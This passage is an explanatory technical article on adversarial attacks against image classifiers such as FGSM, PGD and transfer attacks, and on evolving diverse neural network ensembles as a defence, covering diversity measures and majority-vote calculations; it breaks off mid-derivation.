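# Evolving diverse neural network ensembles as a defence against adversarial attacks

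## Adversarial attacks, ensembles and evolutionary search

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a neural network misclassifies it. In image classification, the change is usually too faint for a person to notice. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) stressed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the same altered image often fools many networks, even ones with different designs and training data. This makes such images a practical threat, because an attacker can prepare them on a substitute network without ever seeing the real one. One proposed defence replaces the single network with an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are combined, and uses evolutionary search to generate and select members that fail on different images.

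### Attacking a single network

An image classifier takes in pixel values and outputs a probability for each class. Many results in this field use CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 pixel colour pictures in ten classes, such as airplane, bird, frog and truck. Training requires a measure of how wrong the network is on a given picture, called the loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class $y$. The loss is about 0.01 when $p_y$ is 0.99 and about 4.6 when $p_y$ is 0.01.

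Training uses backpropagation to compute how the loss changes with each of the network's weights, then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses backpropagation to compute how the loss changes with each pixel value. The result is the input gradient, written $\nabla_x L$, which gives the direction in which changing the input raises the loss fastest.

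The perturbation budget, epsilon ($\epsilon$), limits how far the attacker may go in that direction. Under the most common rule, the $\ell_\infty$ norm, each colour value may change by at most $\epsilon$. The standard budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level scale used to store each colour value. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that this rule matches real threats poorly, since real attackers need not follow it. They defend it because it makes robustness measurable and because a network that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

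The simplest attack spends the whole budget in one step. Goodfellow and colleagues named it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

Each colour value goes up or down by exactly $\epsilon$, depending on the sign of the gradient there. These faint changes can overturn a decision because their effects add up. In a linear classifier with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, they all push the output the same way and shift it by $\epsilon m n$ in total. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so the total shift can be large even when each change is negligible. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that ordinary neural networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, FGSM made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the altered test images.

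FGSM relies on the gradient at the original image staying a good guide all the way to the edge of the budget, which it often does not. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and computes the gradient afresh at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any colour value more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to that limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard attack. They ran it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. From this they conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better.

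That was too optimistic, at least for PGD as people ran it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced many of the failures to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, $p_y$ is so close to 1 that the computer rounds the input gradient to zero, which leaves PGD without a direction to step in. Multiplying a network's raw scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing any of its decisions.

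Their remedy was AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that needs no tuning by hand. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that stays the same when the network's outputs are rescaled. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction, and Square Attack uses random search without gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 networks from published defence papers. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported, in 13 cases by more than ten percentage points.

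Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly when the images are unaltered. A better attack can only lower the measured robust accuracy, so Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence. It has since become the standard test for RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers.

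### What the attacker knows

Everything so far assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the target's weights and can compute its gradients. Carlini and colleagues recommend this as the default assumption, following the cryptographic principle that a system should stay secure even when its design is public.

An attacker without the weights may still be able to send images to the target network and see its outputs. Query-only attacks use these outputs to improve an image by trial and error. Some use the class scores, and others use only the predicted class. In a transfer attack, the attacker doesn't need these outputs, but instead runs a white-box attack on their own network, called the surrogate, and submits the finished image to the target.

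How often adversarial examples transfer between networks depends heavily on the pair of networks and the attack method. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, made adversarial examples with a budget of 16/255, using ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, as the surrogate. Ten small gradient-sign steps (PGD without the random start) fooled ResNet-50 itself on 99.6% of images. The same images fooled VGG-16, an older convolutional network, 36.5% of the time, and a vision transformer, whose architecture is quite different, only 7.5% of the time. Single-step FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on only 49.2% of images but VGG-16 on 54.6%. A stronger white-box attack can therefore transfer less well, apparently because it fits the surrogate too closely. Methods built for transfer close much of the gap. One of them, GRA, fooled VGG-16 on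 84.6% of images and the transformer on 46.3%. Testing a defence only against the plain iterated attack, made on one surrogate, is therefore a rather weak test.

Any of these attackers may also be adaptive. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of how it works. The classic reason to test a defence with adaptive attacks is gradient masking, where the defence hides useful gradients, so weak attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist. An attacker who knows about the masking can switch to a different loss, or recover the missing information through queries.

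Defenders are not good at attacking their own work. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) bypassed thirteen defences from leading conferences, whose inventors had all tested them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. A good AutoAttack score is therefore not enough to show that an unusual defence, such as an evolved ensemble, is robust.

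### Adversarial training

The standard way to harden a single network is adversarial training: attack the network while it learns, and train it on the results. Mądry and colleagues write this as two nested problems,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\delta$ for the perturbation. The inner maximum is the attack, the outer minimum is ordinary training. In practice PGD alters each batch of training images to hurt the network as it currently stands, and the weights are then adjusted to give those altered images their original labels. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried the same with FGSM and cut their network's error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that training on FGSM images at the full CIFAR-10 budget gave no resistance to PGD, so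 the strength of the attack used in training matters.

Their CIFAR-10 network also shows how much measured robustness depends on the attacker. All rows below use the same network and the same budget of 8/255.

| Attack on the network of Mądry and colleagues | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 87.3% |
| Transfer, from a copy trained on unaltered images (PGD, 7 steps) | 86.0% |
| Transfer, from an independent copy with adversarial training (PGD, 7 steps) | 64.2% |
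| White-box (PGD, 7 steps) | 50.0% |
| White-box (PGD, 20 steps) | 45.8% |

Someone who had tested only the first transfer attack would have thought the network nearly invulnerable.

Those figures are from 2017, and the method has improved considerably since. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack with a much larger network and 300 million synthetic training images. They predicted that further scaling would level off near 90%. They estimated human accuracy on the attacked images at about the same level, because some perturbations change what the picture shows. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, surveyed RobustBench entries up to 2024 and found that the best CIFAR-10 network had 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy. Under the 8/255 budget, the defended CIFAR-10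 networks averaged 7.59 points lower clean accuracy than undefended networks of the same or a similar architecture.

Adversarial training is also slow. Bartoldson and colleagues count one training iteration with the usual ten-step attack as nine times the computation of a normal one. A defender could therefore train nine ordinary networks with the computation needed to adversarially train one network of the same size for the same number of iterations, which is part of the appeal of ensembles.

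### Combining several networks

An ensemble of $M$ networks needs a rule for turning $M$ answers into one. The commonest rule is to average the output probabilities:

$$\bar{p}(x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(x)$$

The ensemble predicts the class with the highest average output across its members. In a plain averaged ensemble, the members are independently trained networks that differ only because of their random initial weights and other randomness in training. A diverse ensemble has members that were trained or selected to differ by a stated measure.

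Majority voting counts only each member's top class, so it can give a different result from averaging the members' probabilities. Suppose three networks classify a picture of a dog as either dog or cat. One gives dog a probability of 0.95 and the other two give it 0.40. Averaging gives dog a probability of 0.58 and so picks "dog", because the one confident network outweighs the two less confident ones. Majority voting picks "cat" by two votes to one.

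To a white-box attacker, an averaged ensemble is just one large network. Its input gradient is a weighted sum of the members' gradients,

$$\nabla_x L_{ens} = \sum_{m} w_m \nabla_x L_m, \qquad w_m = \frac{p_{m,y}}{\sum_k p_{k,y}}$$

with $p_{m,y}$ the probability that member $m$ gives to the correct class. Members that still favour the right answer get the largest weights, so PGD automatically concentrates on whichever networks it has not yet fooled. A vote, by contrast, has no useful gradient, because a small change to the image usually leaves every member's top class as it was. That is gradient masking and no real protection: the attacker can compute the perturbation on the averaged probabilities and then submit it to the vote.

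A third rule sends each query to one randomly chosen member. The ensemble's expected accuracy is then the average accuracy of its members, and the attacker cannot know which network will answer. If an image fools one member in five, a single attempt succeeds 20% of the time. With ten attempts and a fresh draw for each, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%, so the protection depends on how many attempts the attacker is allowed. Randomness can also lead defenders to overestimate robustness. Croce and Hein tested six classifiers with a random component, three of them at two budgets. Where the randomness had much influence, they averaged twenty gradients at every step to cancel most of the noise. Robust accuracy was lower than reported in all nine tests, and by more than ten points in seven of them.

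Unlike output averaging, weight averaging produces a single network. Each of its weights is the mean of the corresponding weights in several networks, or in one network at several points in its training. Bartoldson and colleagues use it as a routine setting while training one network. Running the averaged network takes no more compute than running any one of the originals, whereas running an ensemble of ten takes ten times as much. Weight averaging cannot replace output averaging for independently trained networks, because the same visual feature generally sits in different units of each network, and averaging the weights directly tends to scramble the features.

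Averaging the outputs of several networks reliably reduces ordinary mistakes, but it is much less clear whether it reduces those caused by adversarial attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues stated in 2014 that model averaging does not significantly reduce vulnerability to these attacks.

### One generation of evolution

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions and improves it by repeated variation and selection. Using one to search for the weights or architecture of neural networks is called neuroevolution. With a population of twenty image classifiers, one generation might run as follows.

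1. Variation. The algorithm copies some of the networks and alters the copies. Mutation adds small random numbers to the weights, or changes the architecture by inserting a layer, say. Crossover builds a new network from parts of two parents.
2. Training. Each new network learns from the training images by ordinary gradient descent for a while. Some forms of neuroevolution skip this and leave the weights entirely to mutation and selection.
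3. Fitness. Every network receives a score, most simply its clean accuracy on images kept out of training.
4. Selection. Networks with high fitness survive or become parents, the others drop out, and the next generation begins.

Scoring each network's fitness takes the most computation, especially when the network must be trained first. Fifty generations of twenty new networks would require a thousand training runs, although a child that inherits its parent's weights needs much less training than one trained from scratch.

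Without intervention, this loop destroys the variety in its starting population. Suppose the algorithm fills each of the twenty places in the next generation by drawing two networks at random and copying the fitter one. The best network starts with one place. If its descendants stay fitter than the rest, then, ignoring chance, they hold about a third of the places after three generations, four fifths after five and practically all after seven. Carrying the best network over unchanged, a common safeguard against losing it, tends to speed up the takeover. Restricting which networks may breed with each other slows it down. Mutation keeps adding small differences, but selection on accuracy discards most of those that matter, because a network that has drifted far from a good solution usually scores worse before it scores better.

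This convergence is tolerable for someone who wants one good classifier, but it defeats the purpose of an ensemble, since twenty near-copies give about the same answer as any one of them and take twenty times the computation to run. The problem is that the fitness score rates each network alone. A network that correctly classifies a thousand images that every other network also gets right scores higher than one that gets 990 right, including fifty that all the others misclassify. The proposed defence changes the score, or the selection rule, so that the second network is more likely to survive.

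It remains to be seen whether networks selected for difference in this way resist attack better than plainly averaged ones or a single well-trained network. The answer may differ between an attacker who works on a surrogate and one who targets the whole ensemble.

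## Why one perturbed image fools several networks, and why diversity might prevent it

A transfer attack works only if the surrogate and the target fail on the same altered image. It is not obvious why two networks trained separately, from different random weights, would do so. Researchers have proposed several explanations: the networks place their class boundaries in similar positions, their input gradients point in similar directions, they have similar architectures, or they have learned the same predictive but fragile patterns from the data. These explanations overlap, but each suggests a different way to make networks fail on different images.

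### Boundaries and gradients

A decision boundary is the surface, in the space of all possible images, where a network's answer changes from one class to another. If two networks have boundaries close together, a perturbation that crosses one will usually cross the other. Early work found that the successful perturbations around an image span a region of about 25 dimensions, and that two networks share a significant part of it. In *TREND*, Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) report this finding along with the objection that closely aligned boundaries cannot fully explain transfer, because it is often lopsided. They saw this in their own CIFAR-10 tests, where they trained copies of VGG11-BN, a small convolutional network, with either SGD or Adam, two common versions of gradient descent. At a budget of 8/255, 62% of the PGD images that fooled an SGD-trained copy also fooled an Adam-trained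 one, but only 50% transferred the other way.

A short derivation by Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, shows how this can happen. Close to the original image, the target's loss rises roughly in a straight line, so a perturbation $\delta$ raises it by about $\delta \cdot g$, where $g$ is the target's input gradient. Suppose the budget limits the overall length of the perturbation (the $\ell_2$ norm) to $\epsilon$. The attacker spends all of it in the direction of the surrogate's gradient $\hat{g}$, and the target's loss rises by

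$$\Delta L \approx \epsilon \, \frac{\hat{g} \cdot g}{\|\hat{g}\|} = \epsilon \, \|g\| \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker has $\theta = 0$ and gets the full $\epsilon\|g\|$, while a transfer attacker gets the fraction $\cos\theta$. The angle is the same whichever network serves as the surrogate. The gradient's size $\|g\|$ belongs to the target alone, so swapping the two networks can change the result.

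Demontis and colleagues add a third influence, the variability of the surrogate's loss. If the loss has many small peaks that would move with a different training set, the attack may climb one that the target doesn't have. They tested all three influences on classifiers that tell handwritten eights from nines, training surrogates and targets on separate sets of 5,900 digits. The better aligned the surrogate's and target's gradients were, the closer the transfer attack came to the white-box attack in effectiveness. Smoother surrogates transferred better on average, even when trained on only a fifth of the data. The neural networks had two hidden layers of 50 units, and the other models were older kinds of classifier, so the results are weak evidence of how much alignment matters in large image networks. The paper introducing TRS, an ensemble-training method, later expressed the link between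 gradients and transfer as formal bounds.

A low transfer rate between two networks is not enough to show that their weaknesses differ, which matters when selecting networks for diversity. A network may resist transferred images because its gradient points in a different direction or because its gradient is small.

### Predictive but fragile features

Aligned gradients describe how transfer happens, but they leave open why separately trained networks should end up with them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the cause to the training data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful but non-robust if

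$$\mathbb{E}\left[y f(x)\right] > 0 \quad \text{but} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} y f(x + \delta)\right] < 0$$

Some features predict the class on ordinary images, but an attacker can make them indicate the wrong class with a perturbation within the allowed budget. Ordinary training rewards only accurate prediction, so it does not discourage a network from using these features. Two networks trained on similar data will probably both use them.

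To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. They altered each CIFAR-10 picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, set by a fixed rule for each true class, and then relabelled it to match. New networks trained on this set classified 43.7% of the unaltered test images correctly, where guessing would get 10%. Learning from the visible content of the training pictures would have led the networks to the wrong class, so only the faint perturbations could have taught them anything correct. When the false classes were random, accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data.

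To link these features to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues made a mislabelled training set with a ResNet-50 and trained five other architectures on it. The architectures that learned the most from this set were also, after ordinary training, fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. The explanation predicts this correlation, but it rests on only five architectures and could have other causes. They also acknowledge a counterexample by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer and cannot teach a new network to classify well. Shared features are therefore an explanation only for the adversarial examples that transfer, since some others depend on the peculiarities of one network.

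*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that fragile features rely on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones. If so, it may be hard to give each network its own fragile features without changing the useful robust ones.

### Random starts, architecture and training

A plain averaged ensemble relies on random starts to make its members differ. Ravikumar and colleagues trained ten copies of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, that differed only in their random starts. On average, 89.9% of the PGD images that fooled one copy also fooled another when the copies were trained with SGD, and 98.2% did when they were trained with Adam. They conclude that initialisation has no significant effect on transfer, because the rate hardly varies from one pair of copies to the next. This shows that no particular start is special, but random starts can still limit transfer, since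 only 49.1% of images transferred between Adam-trained copies of VGG11-BN.

Differences in architecture seem more promising against simple attacks, because those made on convolutional networks rarely fool vision transformers. The 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues measures how much of this protection stronger attacks remove. The table gives the share of images that each target misclassified at a budget of 16/255. Swin is a second kind of vision transformer, and the momentum attack is an iterated gradient-sign attack that carries part of each step's direction into the next.

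| Attack and surrogate | VGG-16 | Vision transformer | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum attack, on ResNet-50 | 57.9% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| Momentum attack, on four convolutional networks at once | a surrogate itself | 32.2% | 65.3% |
| OPS (random transformations and perturbations), on ResNet-50 | 98.8% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

Attacks also transfer from the vision transformer to convolutional networks. Images made on the transformer with LL2S, a method designed for transformers, fooled ResNet-50 76.8% of the time and VGG-16 90.1% of the time.

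These figures may overstate how many weaknesses the networks share. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, point out that a perturbation as large as 16/255 can damage the picture enough to cause errors in networks with no common weakness. They recommend a budget of 4/255, or targeted attacks, which succeed only if the network gives one particular wrong answer. The benchmark includes targeted attacks at 16/255, and OPS does much worse there, with 19.7% on VGG-16 and 13.0% on the vision transformer. But under L2T, which learns at each step which image transformations to apply, VGG-16 assigned the chosen class to 80.5% of images, the vision transformer to 41.5% and Swin to 84.3%. General damage to the picture is a poor explanation for so many images being assigned the chosen class. So convolutional networks and transformers do appear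 to share weaknesses, even if the untargeted figures exaggerate the extent.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues call the architectural explanation "highly conditional", because the type of training can matter more. They found that attacks transferred weakly between networks of the same architecture when only one was adversarially trained, and more strongly between adversarially trained networks of different architectures.

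Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, kept the surrogate's architecture fixed and changed its training. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, images from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled four other architectures 44.0% of the time on average. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 raised this to 76.0%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, adversarial training instead made the surrogate less effective against ordinarily trained targets. An ordinary ResNet-18 fooled them 83.9% of the time, while two adversarially trained surrogates fooled them only 29.1% and 24.9% of the time. Mądry and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network as the target, and images from another adversarially trained copy did it far more damage than images from an ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, at least, images seem to transfer best between networks trained in the same way.

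*Defense That Attacks* (2025) offers a possible reason. It used integrated gradients, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a decision, and found that adversarially trained networks focus on the same meaningful parts of the image. An attack that disrupts those parts is likely to work on all of these networks. Attribution maps can make this explanation plausible but can't establish the cause. If it is right, adversarially training each member of an ensemble separately may make their remaining weaknesses more alike.

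### The argument for diversity

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a programme called Quantifying Ensemble Diversity for Robust Machine Learning. According to its description, there was recent evidence that diverse ensembles are more robust to adversarial inputs, but "practice has outpaced theory". The programme, now complete, was meant to explore which measures of diversity could support formal guarantees against classes of attack. The hope behind such work depends on five premises, each of which could be false.

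1. Transfer works because networks share weaknesses. The targeted attacks above are good evidence for this. The premise would be wrong if altered images fooled networks equally often whether or not their features and gradients had anything in common, as might happen when the perturbation damages the picture itself.

2. Training or selection can make networks share fewer weaknesses without reducing their accuracy. If fragile features really do predict the class, a network that avoids them gives up information. In the tests by Ravikumar and colleagues, the Adam-trained VGG11-BN copies, with their low transfer rate, had a clean accuracy of 87.2%, while the ResNet-18 copies reached 93.4%. The architectures differ in other ways too, so this is only a hint of a trade-off. The premise would fail if no method could produce networks that transfer less than randomly started ones of equal clean accuracy.

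3. The diversity selected for is the kind that matters. Selection increases whatever the fitness score measures, and networks can disagree on unaltered images, or have very different architectures, while relying on the same fragile features. Evidence against the premise would be a set of ensembles that score higher on the chosen measure, yet fall to the same attacks as often as equally accurate ensembles that score lower.

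4. Members that fail separately make an ensemble that rarely fails. With majority voting this can be calculated. It stops being true if an attack fools the typical member more than half the time, or if the members' failures coincide too often.

5. The attacker cannot search for inputs that fool all the members. Strictly, fooling a majority is enough to defeat a vote. A single practical attack that finds such inputs, within the budget and for most images, would refute this premise.

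The defence can succeed without premise 5 if the attacker prepares images on one unrelated surrogate, but it needs all five premises if the attacker can work on the whole ensemble.

### Five voters

Take an ensemble of five networks that decides by majority vote, and suppose that an attack fools each of them with probability $p$. Count the ensemble as fooled when at least three members are. If the members fail independently, the probability is

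$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

At $p = 0.4$, exactly three members fail in 23.0% of cases, four in 7.7% and all five in 1.0%. The ensemble therefore fails 31.7% of the time, somewhat less often than one network. Voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely, so at $p = 0.6$ the ensemble fails 68.3% of the time, more often than a single member.

Networks trained on the same data are unlikely to fail independently. Suppose instead that in 80% of cases the five networks are all fooled or all correct together, and that they fail independently in the other 20%. At $p = 0.4$ the ensemble's failure rate becomes $0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.317$, or 38.3%.

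| Chance that the attack fools one member | Vote of five, independent failures | Vote of five, shared fate in 80% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 8.2% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 17.2% |
| 40% | 31.7% | 38.3% |
| 60% | 68.3% | 61.7% |

Adding voters doesn't solve this. With 25 independent voters at $p = 0.4$, the failure rate drops to about 15%. If the voters all fail or all succeed together in 80% of cases, the rate is still about 35%, and adding voters can't bring it below 32%.

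The members' individual failure rates only loosely determine the ensemble's failure rate. Suppose every attack fools exactly two of the five members, with the failures spread evenly across the members. Each member then fails on 40% of attacks, but the majority vote never fails. If two thirds of the attacks instead fool exactly three members, again spread evenly, and the rest fool none, each member still fails on 40% of attacks, but the vote fails on 66.7%. This is the strongest reason to select for diversity directly, because changing which members fail together can change the ensemble's failure rate even when each member's stays the same.

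Ravikumar and colleagues tried to exploit this by choosing networks with low transfer between them. One of their ensembles combined an ordinary ResNet-18 with two versions that received images reduced to one and two bits per colour value. With perturbations limited to about 2.5/255, the three networks voting together were 8.43 times as robust as the ordinary network, but only 1.30 and 1.36 times as robust as the two networks with reduced inputs. Combining the networks therefore helped, but most of the gain over the ordinary network came from the coarser inputs.

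### When the attacker chooses the input

The weakest part of the voting calculation is that it treats attacks as random. Independence describes how often the networks' failures coincide across a set of altered images, but an attacker needs only one image on which they coincide and can search for it.

Even if an ensemble's members fail independently, many images can still fool all of them. Ignoring the limits of the colour scale, moving each of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 colour values up or down by the full budget gives $2^{3072}$ altered versions, or about $10^{925}$. If only one version in a million fooled any given member, and five members failed independently across these versions, all five would fail together on one version in $10^{30}$. That would still leave about $10^{895}$ images that fool the whole ensemble. Random guessing would almost never find one, but an attacker can use gradients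 to guide the search.

Under the first-order approximation used by Demontis and colleagues, one perturbation can fool every member of an ensemble even when their input gradients are at right angles to one another. If five members have such gradients, all of size $\|g\|$, a perturbation that follows one member's gradient has no effect on the other four, which is as much diversity as a defender might reasonably hope for. But an attacker who knows all five can follow the sum of their gradients. A perturbation of size $\epsilon$ in that direction raises every member's loss by $\epsilon\|g\|/\sqrt{5}$, about 45% of what the attacker could achieve against one member alone. If 45% of the budget is enough to fool each member separately, this perturbation fools the whole ensemble. To rule out any shared direction of attack, the gradients would have to oppose one another, so that raising one member's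 loss lowered another's.

Demontis and colleagues' experiments with random forests also illustrate how an ensemble's robustness depends on how much the attacker can change. A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which checks a series of individual features. On handwritten digits, small perturbations fooled the forest easily, because the attack altered almost every pixel and so probably affected every path through every tree. The forest was much more robust at detecting Android malware, where the attacker could add at most 30 features to a program and was unlikely to affect all the trees. Image attacks under the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget resemble the digit attack because they can change every colour value, so an ensemble gets little protection merely from having members that look at different parts of an image.

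An attacker who has the members' weights can run this search directly, and an adaptive attack can tailor it to the particular ensemble. Without the weights, the attacker can run it on several surrogate networks instead. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, using four convolutional surrogates instead of one more than doubled the momentum attack's success against both transformers, though none of the surrogates was a transformer.

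## How difference between networks is measured

An evolutionary algorithm needs a numerical measure of difference to select for diverse networks. Researchers have compared networks by their weights, predictions, input gradients and the adversarial examples that fool them. These measures often conflict, so two networks can differ greatly by one measure and be identical by another.

### Weights and architectures

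For two networks with the same architecture, the simplest measure is the distance between their weights:

$$d(A, B) = \|\theta_A - \theta_B\|_2$$

The distance between two networks' weights is a misleading measure of how different the networks are, because the units in a hidden layer have no natural order. For example, a network with one input and two hidden units could compute $3h(2x) + 5h(-x)$, where $h(z)$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. Swapping the two units gives $5h(-x) + 3h(2x)$, which is the same function, but the list of weights changes from (2, −1, 3, 5) to (−1, 2, 5, 3), a Euclidean distance of about 5.1. A layer of 256 units has more than $10^{506}$ possible orderings. An algorithm that rewarded this distance could therefore fill its population with rearranged copies of one network, which would all misclassify the same images.

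Lining up matching units before comparing networks removes this problem, but it doesn't help with rescaling. In the network above, doubling the weight into a hidden unit and halving the weight out of it also leaves every answer unchanged. Weight distance can also be small between networks that give different answers, since a small change to the few weights that feed the output layer can alter many answers.

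Comparing architectures is also unreliable, because inserting a layer that passes its input on unchanged produces a different architecture with the same answers. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception*, call the measurement of structural diversity an open problem. However, structural measures, such as the "spectrum" distance used in some evolutionary work, can rank candidate architectures before any of them are trained.

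### Predictions and errors

An ensemble combines answers, so it makes more sense to compare those. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, studied ten statistics for doing so and noted that diversity had no generally accepted formal definition. Several of the common ones need only four counts. For two networks tested on $N$ images, let $r$ be the number both get right, $w$ the number both get wrong, and $s$ and $t$ the numbers that only the first or only the second gets right. Then:

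$$\text{disagreement} = \frac{s + t}{N}, \qquad \text{double fault} = \frac{w}{N}$$

$$Q = \frac{rw - st}{rw + st}$$

The Q-statistic ranges from −1 to 1 and should be about 0 if the networks err independently. Positive values mean that they tend to fail on the same images. The correlation coefficient and kappa divide the same difference by other combinations of the counts. These two measures are equal whenever the two networks are equally accurate.

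"Disagreement" has two meanings. The formula above counts images that exactly one network gets right. A simpler version counts every image on which the two labels differ, including those where both networks give different wrong labels. An example with ten attacked images shows how much the two counts can differ.

The two networks in pair A misclassify the same four images but give different wrong labels. In pair B, one network misclassifies two images and the other misclassifies two others. The networks in each pair therefore disagree on four images, but only pair A has images that both networks misclassify.

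This comparison is slightly unfair to P, whose networks make twice as many errors. A third pair, R, allows a fairer comparison because each of its networks errs on four images, as in P. The two networks in R are both wrong on only two images, and on each of these they give the same wrong label.

| Measure on ten attacked images | Pair P | Pair Q | Pair R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors made by each network | 4 | 2 | 4 |
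| Share of images with different labels | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Disagreement (exactly one is right) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Double fault | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Q-statistic | 1 | −1 | 0.33 |
| Correlation and kappa | 1 | −0.25 | 0.17 |

Selection based on label differences would rank the three pairs equally. The double-fault measure distinguishes all three, even P and R, whose networks are equally accurate.

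Different wrong labels can help when the ensemble averages probabilities. Suppose one network gives a picture of a dog 0.50 for "cat" and 0.45 for "dog", and another gives it 0.50 for "horse" and 0.45 for "dog". The average is highest for "dog" because the networks favour different wrong classes. ADP, a method for training ensembles, is designed to exploit this by training the members to give different probabilities to the wrong classes.

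Each of the better measures has a weakness. Double fault falls as networks become more accurate, whether or not they differ. Two identical copies of a network with a 1% error rate score 0.01, while two independent networks with 20% error rates score 0.04. That is reasonable for a defender who mainly wants few joint failures, but it makes double fault a poor measure of difference. The Q-statistic reaches its maximum of 1 whenever one network's errors include all of the other's. If one network errs on a single image and the other errs on that image and three more, Q is 1 even though only the first network is right on those three. The lowest possible correlation depends on the networks' accuracy. For two networks that each err on 1% of images, it is about −0.01.

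These measures also depend on which images are counted. If two networks each misclassify 5% of unaltered test images, at least 90% of the images are classified correctly by both. None of these measures can show a difference between the networks on those images, which are the ones an attacker would start from.

Results with these statistics have been discouraging even without an attacker. Shipp and Kuncheva compared ten diversity measures with ten ways of combining classifiers on two datasets. Only double fault and a measure of example difficulty correlated reasonably well with the results of majority voting. This did not surprise them, since both already contain information about accuracy. Kuncheva and Whitaker concluded that their results raised doubts about using diversity measures to build ensembles. Liu and colleagues found kappa useful for discarding bad combinations of networks, but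 the combinations with the lowest kappa were not always the most accurate.

### Why the effect depends on the right answer

This poor record has a mathematical explanation, which two trios of networks can illustrate. Each trio has members A, B and C and decides by majority vote on four attacked images.

| Image | Members fooled in trio 1 | Members fooled in trio 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A, B and C |
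| 2 | A and B | C |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | A |

In both trios, each network misclassifies two images. Each pair has one image that both networks get wrong and two that only one gets right. All the pairwise measures above are therefore the same for both trios, and the Q-statistic is 0 for every pair. But the vote is wrong on three images in trio 1 and on only one in trio 2.

If there are only two classes, trio 2 could even be trio 1 with the correct labels reversed. The networks' outputs would then be the same, so no formula based on outputs alone could distinguish the trios. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that, when the loss counts errors, the difference between the members' average error rate and the ensemble's depends on the correct labels, whatever the combining rule. In the example, the members' average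 error rate is 50%. Voting raises the error rate to 75% for trio 1 and lowers it to 25% for trio 2.

Other losses behave better. For networks that predict a number $y$, and an ensemble that averages their predictions $q_i$ into $\bar{q}$, an identity from 1994 gives

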